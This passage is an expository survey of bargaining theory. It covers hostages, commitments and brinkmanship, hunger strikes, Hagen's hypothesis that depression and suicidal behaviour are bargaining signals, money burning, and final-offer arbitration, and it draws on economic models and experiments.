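Without a hostage, the customer gains 3 by breaking the promise, so a cautious supplier never builds the machine. If the customer first hands over something it values at more than 3 and will lose if it cheats, it does better by keeping the promise. The disagreement point stays at (0, 0), provided the supplier returns the hostage if there is no order, but the feasible set now includes a deal worth 5 to each. The customer's hostage makes both sides richer and is returned unharmed, whereas the thief's only transfers money from one side to the other.

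In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) similarly distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship and support exchange, from credible threats, which are one side's attempts to seize an advantage. He observes that both appear mainly where people have made specialised, irreversible investments, like the supplier's machine.

How much the holder values the hostage also matters. If the supplier could sell it for 4, the sale would cover the loss from a broken promise. But the supplier would be tempted to invent a breach and keep both the payment and the hostage. A hostage that only the giver values removes this temptation, though it doesn't compensate the holder if the giver breaks the promise.

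Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but has no way to make the promise binding. One solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or even to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The secret then serves as a hostage, because the kidnapper can reveal it if the prisoner talks.

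People can also destroy value in advance to support a promise. Schelling notes that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. A less wasteful method is to split an agreement into small steps. If two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, whoever pays second may be tempted to cheat. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one small payment at a time.

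### When both sides burn their bridges

In Nash's threat game, both parties can bind themselves to their threats and still reach a deal, because they make their demands afterwards. Parties that bind themselves to their demands can make a deal impossible. For example, if they have 10 units to divide and each commits to accepting no less than 7, no division satisfies both.

| | Party 2 stays flexible | Party 2 commits to 7 |
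|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Party 1 commits to 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each party wants to commit if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other commits. Whoever is known to have committed first therefore wins. If they must choose at the same time, each may end up committing 40% of the time, which makes the two choices equally good. Both then commit in 16% of cases and get nothing. Their average payoff is 4.2, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

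Schelling shows how slow communication creates this danger. If the parties bargain by letter, and a demand becomes binding when its author signs it, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. A party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can deter them from committing, so only the other side can prevent a stalemate by holding back.

Once two parties are deadlocked, both would like to undo their commitments, but they disagree about who should give way. A skilful negotiator may help an opponent find an excuse to do so. For example, an employer could show a union that a smaller raise is consistent with the principle the union has publicly defended. To benefit from the concession, the employer must also avoid calling it a surrender.

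### Commitments that probably won't hold

Many public commitments are much weaker than a burned bridge. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who said in May 2015 that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour rules. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his "red lines" in return for a €86 billion rescue package. Most observers had expected him to give way, which raises the question of why he drew the lines at all.

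In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it. Each attempt has a small probability of success, and neither side can see whether the other's has worked. If the proposals are incompatible, a party whose attempt failed can still insist on its own price or compromise. They settle between the two prices if both compromise, and there is no sale if both insist.

The model shows why people make slightly excessive demands. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units of money, each attempt at commitment succeeds with probability 5%, and a compromise falls halfway between the demands. In equilibrium, each side asks for 5.25. A party that insists gets 5.25 if the other is free to compromise and nothing if the other is committed, for an average of 0.95 × 5.25 = 4.99. A party that compromises gets 5 if the other is free and 4.75 if the other is committed, which also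 averages 4.99. Both sides compromise when they can, so they usually get 5 each, and the talks fail only when both are committed, once in 400 cases. If one party asked for more, the other would have a reason to insist.

As the probability of commitment shrinks, the two demands converge on a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution. If the buyer's chance of being committed is proportional to k_b and the seller's to k_s, the price maximises

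(buyer's gain)^(k_b/α) × (seller's gain)^(k_s/(1 − α)),

where α measures how close a compromise comes to the buyer's proposal. With money and α = 1/2, a party that is twice as likely to be committed gets two-thirds of the gains, even if both probabilities are tiny. So red lines that will probably fade can still affect the terms, but two sides with equally weak commitments end up where they would have been without them.

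Skill at haggling reduces a bargainer's share of the gains. If compromises usually favour the buyer, the buyer has less reason to insist on its own price, so the seller can safely ask for more. If both sides are equally likely to commit themselves and compromises go two-thirds of the way towards the buyer's proposal, the buyer gets only a third of the gains.

### When backing down has a price

A negotiator may also be free to back down but face a penalty for doing so, like the union officials who risk their jobs. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this case. Two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party can stick to its own or concede. A party that concedes accepts the other's offer and also incurs a penalty, which in the simplest version is k times the amount it gives up. If both stick, they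 try again in the next round, and each values a payoff less the longer it waits.

Suppose the parties are about to split 10 units 8 to 2, each loses 10% of its payoff by waiting a round, and k is 1 for both. Party 2 can do better by demanding 2.3 units.

- Party 1 can concede 0.3 and pay a cost of 0.3, which leaves it with 7.4. If it sticks and gets 8 a round later, that is worth only 7.2, so it concedes.
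- Party 2 would get 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 by backing down. Waiting for its original 2 is worth 1.8, so it sticks.

A party with a large share loses more by waiting than a party with a small share, so it is more willing to concede a little and its commitment is weaker. This rules out very unequal deals. With these numbers, each party gets between a third and two-thirds of the total if both always expect to agree without delay. If k is 10 for both, the range narrows to about 48–52%.

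As the costs of conceding become very large, only one division remains. The ratio of party 1's payoff to party 2's approaches

(k₁/k₂) × (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁),

where δ is the fraction of a payoff's value that a party keeps after waiting one round. If the parties are equally patient but party 1 finds it twice as costly to back down, party 1 gets two-thirds. The cost is a source of strength that party 1 never has to pay, because in these equilibria the parties agree at once.

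The **Kalai bargaining solution** divides the gains in a fixed ratio, and it can differ from Nash's. Dutta borrows an example from Ehud Kalai in which two people divide 100 chips. If each person gets a dollar per chip, both solutions give them 50 chips each. If player 1 instead gets three dollars per chip, the Nash solution still gives each player 50 chips, worth $150 to player 1 and $50 to player 2. The Kalai solution with equal proportions gives player 1 only 25 chips and player 2 75, so each gets $75.

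Tatur and Dutta disagree about what makes a commitment powerful. In Dutta's model, a party gets a better deal when conceding would cost it more. Tatur also considers a version where a successful commitment imposes a cost of random size. In the equilibria he finds most plausible, a commitment's power depends on how often the party faces any cost at all, and raising the cost brings no further benefit as long as it is sometimes prohibitive. The results differ because Dutta's bargainers know each other's costs and can calculate how far to push, while Tatur's face opponents who are probably bluffing.

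Dutta also assumes that a party is penalized only for conceding within a round and can lower its demand in the next round without penalty, so a commitment works only for a short time. He defends the assumption by noting that the public notices an open surrender more readily than a quiet change of position. In talks with the United States in the 1980s, Canada's public claim to sovereignty over Arctic waters left its negotiators little room to compromise, until they sidestepped the question in a later round.

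### Risking a disaster instead of choosing it

A party that cannot commit to a threat that would hurt it to carry out may still make the threat work by carrying it out only in part, or only with some probability. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who fell out with his ambassador. D'Eon threatened to reveal letters about Louis XV's secret preparations to invade Britain unless he received money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything could have made him hated in both countries, so the king had little reason to believe he would do it. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few small extracts and hints. France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

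In the model, a blackmailer demands a continuous stream of payments. Suppose a war would cost the blackmailer 40 and the victim 100. If the only choices are war and peace, the victim can safely refuse, since the blackmailer would lose 40 by starting a war and could collect nothing afterwards.

Now suppose the blackmailer can take a visible action that has a 10% chance of starting a war, such as firing a shot over the victim's head. The blackmailer's expected loss from war is then 4. If the victim resumes payments when no war follows, the action is worthwhile as long as the payments are worth more than about 4.4. The victim knows that the blackmailer will repeat the action after every refusal, which would eventually lead to war, and so prefers to pay any amount below 100. The blackmailer can therefore extract almost everything the victim would lose in a war, without starting one. This works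 only if the risk is low enough. If each shot had a 75% chance of starting a war, even payments worth nearly 100 would not justify firing it.

This depends heavily on what the two sides expect. The blackmailer shoots because the victim would stop paying for good if a refusal went unpunished, and the victim pays because it expects more shots. If the victim expects no shots and the blackmailer expects no payments, neither has a reason to start. Schwarz and Sonin also describe equilibria where the victim regularly stops paying and the blackmailer regularly risks war, so war eventually breaks out even though both sides fully understand the situation.

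Schelling recommends dividing a threat into smaller ones for a related reason. An aid recipient may not believe a donor country that threatens to end all aid over any misuse, because ending the aid would hurt both. Threats of small cuts for small abuses are easier to believe, and the first few cuts serve as lessons. He adds that landlords can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force.

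### An experiment with a nuclear option

*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) tested what happens when one bargainer has a devastating threat but no way to commit to it. Pairs of Americans recruited online had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by exchanging proposals, without sending messages. They could propose any whole-number split except 50–50, which the experimenters excluded so that people would actually bargain. Each person played 11 rounds, usually with a new partner, and each player's payoff for failing to agree ranged from 30 to 60 tokens. In some rounds the two players' payoffs for failing to agree added up to 100 or more, so together they had nothing to gain from a deal.

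The experiment had three treatments:

- **Baseline.** If the players failed to agree, they received the disagreement payoffs.
- **Nuke.** After a failure, player B could choose to reduce player A's payoff to 0 and B's own to 9.
- **Threat.** Player B had the same option but had to activate it first. If B did so during the talks, A saw a flashing red frame.

B players who cared only about money would never use the option to destroy the payoffs, because it always cost them at least 21 tokens and came too late to affect the deal. 85% of B players never used it, and it destroyed the payoffs in fewer than 3% of all rounds. B players were more likely to use it when failure would leave A well off and B badly off. Players had predicted that B would use it after about 17% of failures in the Nuke treatment and 24% in the Threat treatment, but the estimated rate was about 11% in both.

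The option frightened A players into accepting worse deals than in the baseline, but it did not make B players richer overall. It also led to more agreements, but mostly in rounds where the two players' combined earnings would have been at least as high without one, and B sometimes paid to use the option. In the Nuke treatment, A earned 2.5 tokens less per round on average than in the baseline, and B earned 0.6 less, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Total earnings fell by about 3% in the Nuke treatment and nearly 4% in the Threat treatment, where B again made no significant gain on average.

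B did benefit from the threat in one situation, though the average doesn't show it. In that situation, failure to agree would give A 60 tokens and B 30, and if B used the option, A would lose 60 and B only 21. If B were bound to use it, the equal-split formula would raise B's share by (60 − 21)/2 = 19.5 tokens. B earned 6.7 more in the Threat treatment and 1.8 more in the Nuke treatment. When the disagreement payoffs were reversed, the option would hurt B more than A, and B gained nothing from having it. This fits the rule that a threat should hurt the other side more, but most of the benefit disappears when the threat might be empty.

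Activating the option did seem to make stubborn opponents offer more. B players activated it during the talks in 17% of rounds, usually after receiving low offers, and A's offers then rose by about 8 tokens. Offers tend to rise anyway as time runs out. But these A players had been offering less than others at the same stage before activation, and they largely caught up afterwards.

B could not build a reputation in the experiment, because partners changed and A players did not learn until the end whether anyone had used the option. B also could not destroy A's payoff a little at a time, as d'Eon did with his extracts. Experienced negotiators who could do either might do better. The most common reasons B players gave for using the option were retaliation (29%), curiosity (26%) and anger (22%), so the threat was believable partly because people do not always act in their own financial interest.

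## Self-harm as a signal or an appeal

The players in the nuclear-option experiment could destroy an opponent's tokens, but some people harm only themselves, or threaten to. This takes nothing material from the other side and doesn't commit the person to anything. Under the equal-split formula, it lowers their share because only their own fallback gets worse. They can still get a better deal if the other side cares about them, fears blame or learns something from what they do.

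### The man on the porch

Suppose Schelling's man, who threatens to stab himself on a householder's porch unless he gets $10, would suffer as much from the wound as from losing $1,000. Let h be the most the householder would pay to prevent the stabbing.

| | Man | Householder |
|---|---|---|
| **Householder pays** | 10 | −10 |
| **Householder refuses, man walks away** | 0 | 0 |
| **Householder refuses, man stabs himself** | −1,000 | −h |

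If q is the chance that the man means it, the householder does better to pay when

q × h > 10.

If h is zero, the householder can refuse even a man who is certain to go ahead. If h is $200, paying is worthwhile whenever the chance that he will go ahead is above 5%. The man's own loss does not appear in the condition, and matters only because it makes the threat hard to believe. That is why Schelling thinks he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

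With h at $200, carrying out the threat would hurt the man five times as much as the householder. The threat can still work because there is no surplus to split, as with the two drivers on the narrow road.

The householder may dislike seeing a stranger hurt or worry about what the neighbours will think. Some societies have had customs that strengthened the second motive. History News Network's *When did people start going on hunger strikes?* (2006) describes how people in pre-Christian Ireland fasted on a lord's doorstep to embarrass him into putting right an injustice, and creditors in India fasted in public to collect debts. *Testing the bargaining vs. inclusive fitness models of suicidal behavior* (Syme, Garfield and Hagen, 2015) quotes an account of a stricter custom, in which a debtor whose creditor died by suicide over an unpaid debt owed the family the debt, the cost of the funeral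 and substantial compensation. Under such a rule, h is large even if the debtor feels nothing about the death.

Weakness can serve as an appeal in the same way. Schelling observes that a government unable to collect taxes or defend itself may receive aid it would not get if it could manage its own resources. The aid depends on the donor not wanting the government to collapse.

### Hunger strikes and their audiences

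A hunger strike is less like a labour strike than the name suggests. *When Costs are Benefits* (Biggs, 2014) points out that striking workers would be delighted if a wealthy socialist replaced their lost wages, since the employer would still be losing profits. A hunger striker would gain no such advantage by secretly eating, because the suffering conveys the message.

The government is in the householder's position. Suppose conceding would harm the government by g, a prisoner's death would harm it by b, mostly through blame, and the prisoner will hold out until death with probability q. Conceding is better if q × b > g. If a death would harm the government five times as much as conceding, it should concede when it thinks the chance of a death is above 20%.

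Officials can respond by making a death less likely. The British government force-fed prisoners, and the 1913 "Cat and Mouse" Act allowed it to release starving suffragettes and rearrest them once they had recovered. An official register begun that year, with data published by Villanova University, lists 1,239 cases of other prisoners refusing food up to 1940. Prison doctors routinely force-fed convicted prisoners.

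Conceding can also hurt a government more than the demand itself would, because it may encourage more hunger strikes. A government that expects this has to include those later strikes in g. In April 1920 the authorities in Dublin released 90 hunger strikers from Mountjoy prison within three days, which encouraged further hunger strikes, according to the history site Century Ireland. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, counts the success of hunger strikes in early 1923 among the causes of a mass hunger strike later that year.

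The blame usually comes from onlookers. Biggs distinguishes how a protester's suffering affects potential supporters, the uninvolved public and the authorities, and judges the effects on the authorities to be minor. *The Warden's Dilemma as Nested Game* (Denny 2019) also treats third parties as essential to the contest between a prisoner and a warden. But onlookers do not respond equally to all suffering. Biggs notes that in the 1980s people in English-speaking countries responded strongly to repression in South Africa but hardly noticed more brutal repression elsewhere in Africa.

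Authorities who understand this may try to avoid hurting anyone. When Martin Luther King Jr. and his allies campaigned against segregation in Albany, Georgia, the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, arrested protesters peacefully. King later said that the movement there had gradually died without winning any of its demands. Protesters can respond by inflicting hardship on themselves, but Biggs doubts that suffering alone wins such struggles. The civil rights movement also used boycotts and sit-ins, which cost white business owners money.

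### How often hunger strikes succeed

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) used press reports to study hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004. It found that the strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful" against the state. *Achieving justice by starvation* (Hagesæter, 2014) also used media reports, and sorted strikes by whether they ended in concession, surrender, death or force. Coalition governments were more willing to concede, and strikers had slightly better chances in countries that were not democracies. The finding about non-democracies is surprising if governments concede to avoid blame from voters. It may arise because reporters hear of a strike in a closed country only when the strikers already have powerful supporters abroad.

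*Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) covers the medical records of 292 hunger strikes in New Jersey prisons between 2005 and 2015. Half lasted two days or less. None was a mass strike, and nobody died. Prisoners in disciplinary housing began about three-quarters of the strikes, often to protest against their punishment or to ask for a move.

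Staff did something that satisfied the prisoner in 24 of these strikes, or 8%. But another 241 ended for reasons that aren't in the records. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if none of those prisoners won anything, to 91%, if they all did. Since most gave up within three days, a rate near the bottom of that range seems more likely. These prisoners were also acting alone, over private complaints, with few people outside to blame the prison.

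Newspapers probably overlook most strikes of this kind. Historians have a similar bias, as Biggs explains in describing his research project *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*. Six Irish republicans who starved to death have received more attention than all the other republican hunger strikers, who he estimates numbered at least 10,000. In the vast majority of cases, either the prisoner or the authorities backed down. Biggs planned to collect records on every striker and compare the strikers with prisoners from the same movements who chose not to strike.

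Even with complete records, if prisoners strike mainly when they expect the government to give way, their success rate exaggerates what a strike would achieve at other times. According to The Nation's *Starving for Justice*, *Starving for change* also found that hunger strikes are more common in periods of general protest, so a government may be conceding to the crowds outside rather than to the strikers. But records of strikes also leave out successes won by the threat alone. In 1930 the Viceroy of India, Lord Irwin, hesitated to arrest Gandhi partly because Gandhi might go on hunger strike in prison.

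Biggs suggests a way to test whether governments respond to the chance of a death. A government that is already executing prisoners has shown that it can tolerate their deaths, so a hunger strike is less useful as a bluff, and hunger strikes should be less common.

### When a loss is convincing

Accepting a loss can also show how much a person wants something. A determined bargainer may get poor terms because the other side cannot tell determination from bluffing, a point Slantchev (2014) makes about international crises. Claiming to be determined does not help, because a bluffer would make the same claim.

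Suppose that winning a concession is worth V_D to a determined protester and V_L to a less determined one. The government would give in to the first but not to the second, because the first would go on causing trouble. A visible sacrifice that costs either of them c can tell them apart if

V_L < c < V_D.

If the determined protester would gain V_D = 10 and the less determined one V_L = 4, a sacrifice of 5 distinguishes them, because only the determined protester would gain more than they gave up. A sacrifice of 3 wouldn't distinguish them, since both would make it, and neither would make a sacrifice of 12. If the sacrifice is harder on one of them than on the other, each compares the gain with their own loss, c_D or c_L, so the condition becomes c_D < V_D and c_L > V_L.

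This kind of sacrifice differs from burning a bridge because it shows existing determination and doesn't add to it. A protester who has spent a month in jail is as free to give up as before. It also differs from a threat in Nash's model, which does the threatener no harm if it succeeds. A sacrifice hurts the protester even when it works, so the determined protester in the example gains only 5 from a concession worth 10. If the government would have given in to everyone anyway, the protester would have suffered for nothing.

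Leaders may first need to convince their own side that they are sincere. Biggs argues that followers reasonably suspect leaders of using a movement for private gain, and that an opportunist would not give up more than they stood to gain personally. In 1918 Gandhi was advising locked-out textile workers in Ahmedabad, and one of his staff reported the workers' complaint that he came and went by car and ate well while they suffered. The next day he gave up food and cars until the workers got a 35% raise or all died fighting for it. The employers agreed to a compromise two days later, though the fast put pressure on them as well as on the workers.

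King's experience in Albany shows how an opponent can interfere with such a signal. He went to jail in 1961 saying that he expected to spend Christmas there, but posted bond two days later, after local leaders told him that the city had offered concessions. The mayor denied this, and King looked like a leader who got people into trouble and then left them. When a court convicted him some months later, he chose 45 days in jail over a $178 fine. The mayor secretly arranged for someone to pay the fine, so King had to leave jail.

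Sacrifice can also be evidence of how serious a grievance is. Defenders of segregation made their own arguments, and one senator from Mississippi compared white Southerners' resistance to Gandhi's, so a distant observer could not easily tell from speeches how much segregation hurt black Southerners. Black Southerners' willingness to face assault and jail for the right to eat at a lunch counter was harder to dismiss.

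### Hagen's hypothesis about depression and self-harm

The anthropologist Edward Hagen has proposed that depression and suicidal behaviour evolved partly as ways of getting help from people with a stake in the sufferer. The hypothesis is about why humans have these emotions, and does not imply that people in distress are calculating or that their distress is not real.

People who suffer a serious setback often need help. If nobody has a reason to doubt them, tears may be enough, as *Strength is negatively associated with depression* explains. But a girl who says a relative has abused her, or who refuses a marriage her parents arranged, may face people who would rather not believe her. She then needs a signal that someone without a serious problem would not send. Risking one's life can be such a signal, because a person whose life is going well has more to lose. Syme and colleagues compare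 it to the loud begging of baby birds, which may attract predators but persuades the parents to bring more food.

The sufferer also learns who values her by seeing who helps and who stays away. Like the man on the porch, she can influence only people who would mind losing her.

Depression may pressure others as well as inform them. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* (Hagen and Rosenström, 2016) describes loss of interest as an unconscious way of withholding benefits one normally provides. A new mother with too little support may become depressed and do less for the baby, which compels her husband and family to do more. To that extent depression resembles a labour strike, and it belongs with pure self-harm only insofar as it works by persuading people.

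According to the hypothesis, most suicidal behaviour evolved to improve the person's circumstances, and deaths are its rare and tragic result. Among young adults in the United States, there are 10 to 100 or more attempts for every death. Self-harm is still very dangerous. In a study cited by Syme and colleagues, people who had harmed themselves were 66 times as likely as the general population to die by suicide within a year.

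### Testing the hypothesis

Syme and colleagues compared Hagen's bargaining account with Denys deCatanzaro's theory that suicide evolved among people who were unlikely to have more children and had become a burden on their relatives. They collected 474 descriptions of suicidal behaviour in 53 cultures from a large archive of anthropologists' writings and coded each for features that either theory predicts. They found widespread support for most elements of the bargaining account and limited support for deCatanzaro's theory, which might apply mainly to older people in harsh environments.

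The support is weaker than it may sound. The two most common features, conflict and a threat to the person's prospects, each appeared in just under half of the descriptions. Threatened prospects and powerlessness appeared in about 85% of the cultures, but one description was enough for a culture to count. Two of the three researchers coded the descriptions and knew both theories, though they recorded evidence only where the text was explicit. About 85% of the descriptions involved deaths, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about people who survive. Anthropologists may be more likely to hear about and record deaths.

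Conflict and powerlessness are also consistent with other explanations of depression. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, lists theories in which depression stops people from continuing a hopeless struggle for status, or makes them concentrate on solving a difficult problem. Both would predict depression among people who are losing a conflict. Unlike them, the bargaining account also predicts that others will respond with help.

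*Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts* (2022) tested that prediction more directly, in an experiment where 1,240 people recruited online read about someone who claimed to need substantial help, though others had reason to doubt it. Readers were more likely to believe the claim and offer support when the person showed signs of depression or suicidality than when the person only asked for help or cried. They also thought the person less manipulative. But the stories were fictional and only about women, and readers didn't have to provide the help they offered.

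The psychologists C. A. Soper and Todd Shackelford rejected the hypothesis, and Gaffney, Adams and colleagues (2023) replied in *Evolution and Human Behavior*. One objection is that people often hide their suicidal feelings, which would make those feelings useless as a signal. The reply cites a review of 36 studies covering 14,601 people who died by suicide, of whom 44.5% had communicated their intention. That is too many to dismiss as exceptions, but more than half had no recorded communication. Gaffney and colleagues consider the 44.5% figure an underestimate.

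Soper and Shackelford also argue, citing two years of fieldwork among the Bimin-Kuskusmin of Papua New Guinea, that deaths outnumber attempts in small societies, where conditions may be closer to those in which humans evolved. Gaffney and colleagues reply that in the same study women made 93 threats and 18 attempts, against 11 deaths. Men made only one attempt, against 18 deaths. Bimin-Kuskusmin men who survived an attempt faced utter scorn, so an appeal could lose them respect instead of winning help.

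Gaffney and colleagues concede that they have not proved that the benefits of self-harm outweighed its disadvantages over human evolution, as the hypothesis requires. There is better evidence that people respond to signs of serious distress than that distress evolved to produce this response. If the hypothesis is right, people who are believed when they first ask for help should have less need for a more dangerous signal.

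### Burning money without burning it

In some games, merely being able to harm oneself is an advantage. Suppose two players, who both know all the payoffs, choose between A and B at the same time. Each wants to match the other, but player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

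Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and nothing in the table favours either. Now suppose player 1 can first burn 1.5 units of their own money in front of player 2. Eric van Damme in 1989, and Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel in 1992, showed how this option can select the outcome player 1 prefers.

1. Burning the money and then choosing B would leave player 1 with at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Player 1 can be sure of at least 0 by not burning, so would never do this.
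2. If player 2 sees the money burn, player 2 should therefore expect A, and choose A too. Player 1 can get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 in this way.
3. Not burning and then choosing B would give player 1 at most 1, which is less than 1.5. If player 1 does not burn the money, player 2 should again expect A.
4. Player 2 therefore chooses A in either case, and player 1 gets 3 without burning anything.

Inferring what someone will do next from what they have just given up is called **forward induction**. The simple argument works for any sacrifice between 1 and 2. A smaller one might still be worthwhile before choosing B, and a larger one would not be, even before choosing A. Unlike a hunger striker, player 1 has no hidden determination to reveal. The option to burn money affects only what player 2 expects player 1 to do.

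For the argument to work, player 2 must make a difficult inference from player 1's decision not to burn anything. The argument also favours player 1 only because player 2 cannot burn anything. If both could burn the same amount at the same time, the game would be symmetrical and the reasoning could not favour either. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested the idea in an experiment published in 2005. The option did help the players who had it, but Huck and Müller attributed this more to the advantage of appearing to move first than to forward induction.

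*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies a different question, in which a trading scheme burns the money rather than either party. A buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them. They report their values to the scheme, which determines whether they trade and at what prices. The scheme burns money if it charges the buyer more than it pays the seller. Each trader must be willing to take part, and honest reporting must be each trader's best choice no matter what the other reports.

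Without burning, any such scheme amounts to setting a price, perhaps at random, without using the reports. No single price suits both a seller and buyer who value the item at 1 and 2 and another pair who value it at 11 and 12. A scheme that always let both pairs trade would lose money when a seller who values the item at 1 met a buyer who values it at 12, because to keep the reports honest it could charge the buyer no more than 2 and would have to pay the seller at least 11. A scheme that lets each pair trade only some of the time can avoid this loss, but has to burn money in other cases.

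Babaioff and colleagues prove that burning money in this way can increase both traders' average gains by an arbitrarily large factor. However, no scheme of this kind can guarantee any fixed fraction of the gains that the traders could make if their values were public. When the two values are independent, burning money never helps if the scheme makes no random decisions, or if honesty only has to be best on average against an honest trader. The traders accept the waste in exchange for a scheme that they cannot profit from deceiving, and both can gain. Player 1's option to burn money, by contrast, creates no new gains and leaves player 2 with 1 instead of a possible 3.

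## Final-offer arbitration: bargaining against a predicted award

American laws often forbid police officers and firefighters to strike. If their union and a city cannot agree on pay, many states send the dispute to an arbitrator, an outsider who hears both sides and makes a binding decision. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, by Kong, Silveira and Tang, reports that about 30 states had such a rule for at least some public employees by 2000. Both sides, and researchers, can look up past awards to predict what will happen if the talks fail. Researchers rarely get such a clear view of this outcome, called the disagreement point.

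Suppose a union and an employer both expect an arbitrator to award a weekly raise of a, and arbitration would cost the union c₁ and the employer c₂ in the same units. A raise only moves money from one to the other, so there is no new wealth to share and S is zero. The equal-split formula then gives a raise of a + (c₂ − c₁)/2. If they expect $100 and their costs are equal, they settle on $100. Lowering the expected award by a dollar also lowers the settlement by a dollar, so both sides want to influence the arbitrator. They might make extreme offers, and an employer that says it can't afford a raise might even gain by making itself poorer.

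### The chilling effect

In **conventional arbitration**, the arbitrator may impose any award. Critics have long suspected that arbitrators split the difference between the two sides' last offers. If they do, a side that concedes during bargaining can expect a worse award. When the employer offers $80 and the union demands $120, the award is $100. If the union comes down to $110 and the talks still fail, the award drops to $95. Each side therefore does better to stay at an extreme, a problem known as the **chilling effect**.

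Kritikos's *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (2005) recounts an extreme version of the complaint. Borchardt argued that German unions in the late 1920s made excessive demands, employers offered no raise, and arbitrators split the difference. On this account, the resulting wages deepened the depression that drove voters to the Nazis, so the unions were partly to blame for Hitler's rise. Other scholars fiercely disputed this.

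In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed a remedy, **final-offer arbitration**, in which the arbitrator must choose one of the two parties' last offers. An extreme offer becomes risky because the arbitrator may choose the other one. Stevens hoped that both sides would become more reasonable and usually settle on their own. Major League Baseball has used the method for salary disputes since the 1970s, and a federal law has applied it to some medical bills since 2022, as Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*.

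### How far apart the final offers end up

Final offers do not meet in the middle, even in theory. Henry Farber worked out where they end up in 1980, and Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill did so in 1983. Let e be the employer's offer, u the union's, and z the raise that the arbitrator considers fair. Neither side knows z, but both know how likely each value is. F(x) is the probability that z is below x, and f(x) is the density, which measures how concentrated the probability is around x. The arbitrator picks the closer offer, so the employer wins if z is below the midpoint, (e + u)/2. With F and f taken at the midpoint, the average award is

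F × e + (1 − F) × u.

1. If the union asks for one more dollar, it gains a dollar whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F. But the midpoint rises by 50 cents, so the union loses u − e with an extra probability of f/2. It stops raising its demand when 1 − F = (u − e) × f/2.
2. The employer faces the same choice in reverse, and stops lowering its offer when F = (u − e) × f/2.
3. F and 1 − F are therefore equal, so each side wins half the time and the midpoint is the median, m.
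4. Putting one half in place of F gives u − e = 1/f(m).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 1/f(m) is σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ. If the median is $100 and the standard deviation is $10, the employer offers $87.50 and the union asks for $112.50. Asking for one more dollar would gain the union 50 cents on average, because it wins half the time. It would also lower the union's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, which would cost it 2% of the $25 gap, or 50 cents, so the union has no reason to change its demand.

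The gap between the two sides' final offers grows with their uncertainty about what the arbitrator will consider fair. If the fair award is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, one side proposes $0 and the other $100, as Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004) explain in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*.

In the example with a standard deviation of $10, the award under final-offer arbitration is always $12.50 from the median. A conventional arbitrator who ignored the offers and awarded a fair raise would typically be about $10 away. The extra risk was supposed to push cautious bargainers towards a deal. However, final-offer arbitration also rules out rare extreme awards such as $70 or $130, so a party that mainly fears a very bad award may prefer it.

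Risk aversion also affects the offers. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer and is more likely to win. Kong and colleagues estimate that police and fire unions in New Jersey were the more risk-averse party. The unions' moderate offers raised the average award in arbitrated cases, but they would have been better off less risk-averse, because their risk aversion made them willing to settle for a lower raise to avoid arbitration.

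### Why the experiments disagree

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether final-offer arbitration reduces disputes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues compared it with conventional arbitration, drawing the arbitrator's fair awards from the same distribution under both. The dispute rate was at least as high under final-offer arbitration, and about 10 percentage points higher in the closest comparison. Disputes were much rarer without arbitration, when a pair that failed to agree lost everything. Kritikos gives the rates as 11% without arbitration and 34% with conventional arbitration. People evidently try harder to agree when they would lose more by failing. Under conventional arbitration, they also disagreed less when the awards were more uncertain.

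Participants in the two procedures saw different information, which weakens the comparison. Those in conventional arbitration saw 100 past awards, while those in final-offer arbitration saw past pairs of offers and which one had won. The second list did not show the extreme values of z, so final-offer arbitration may have looked safer than it was.

Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, removed this difference by showing everyone the same kind of list. Forty-eight pairs of students bargained over a number that determined how they divided $2. One player wanted a low number and the other a high one, and 500 gave an even split. A computer drew the fair award from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60. Each pair played five rounds under each arbitration procedure and five in which failing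 to agree left both with nothing.

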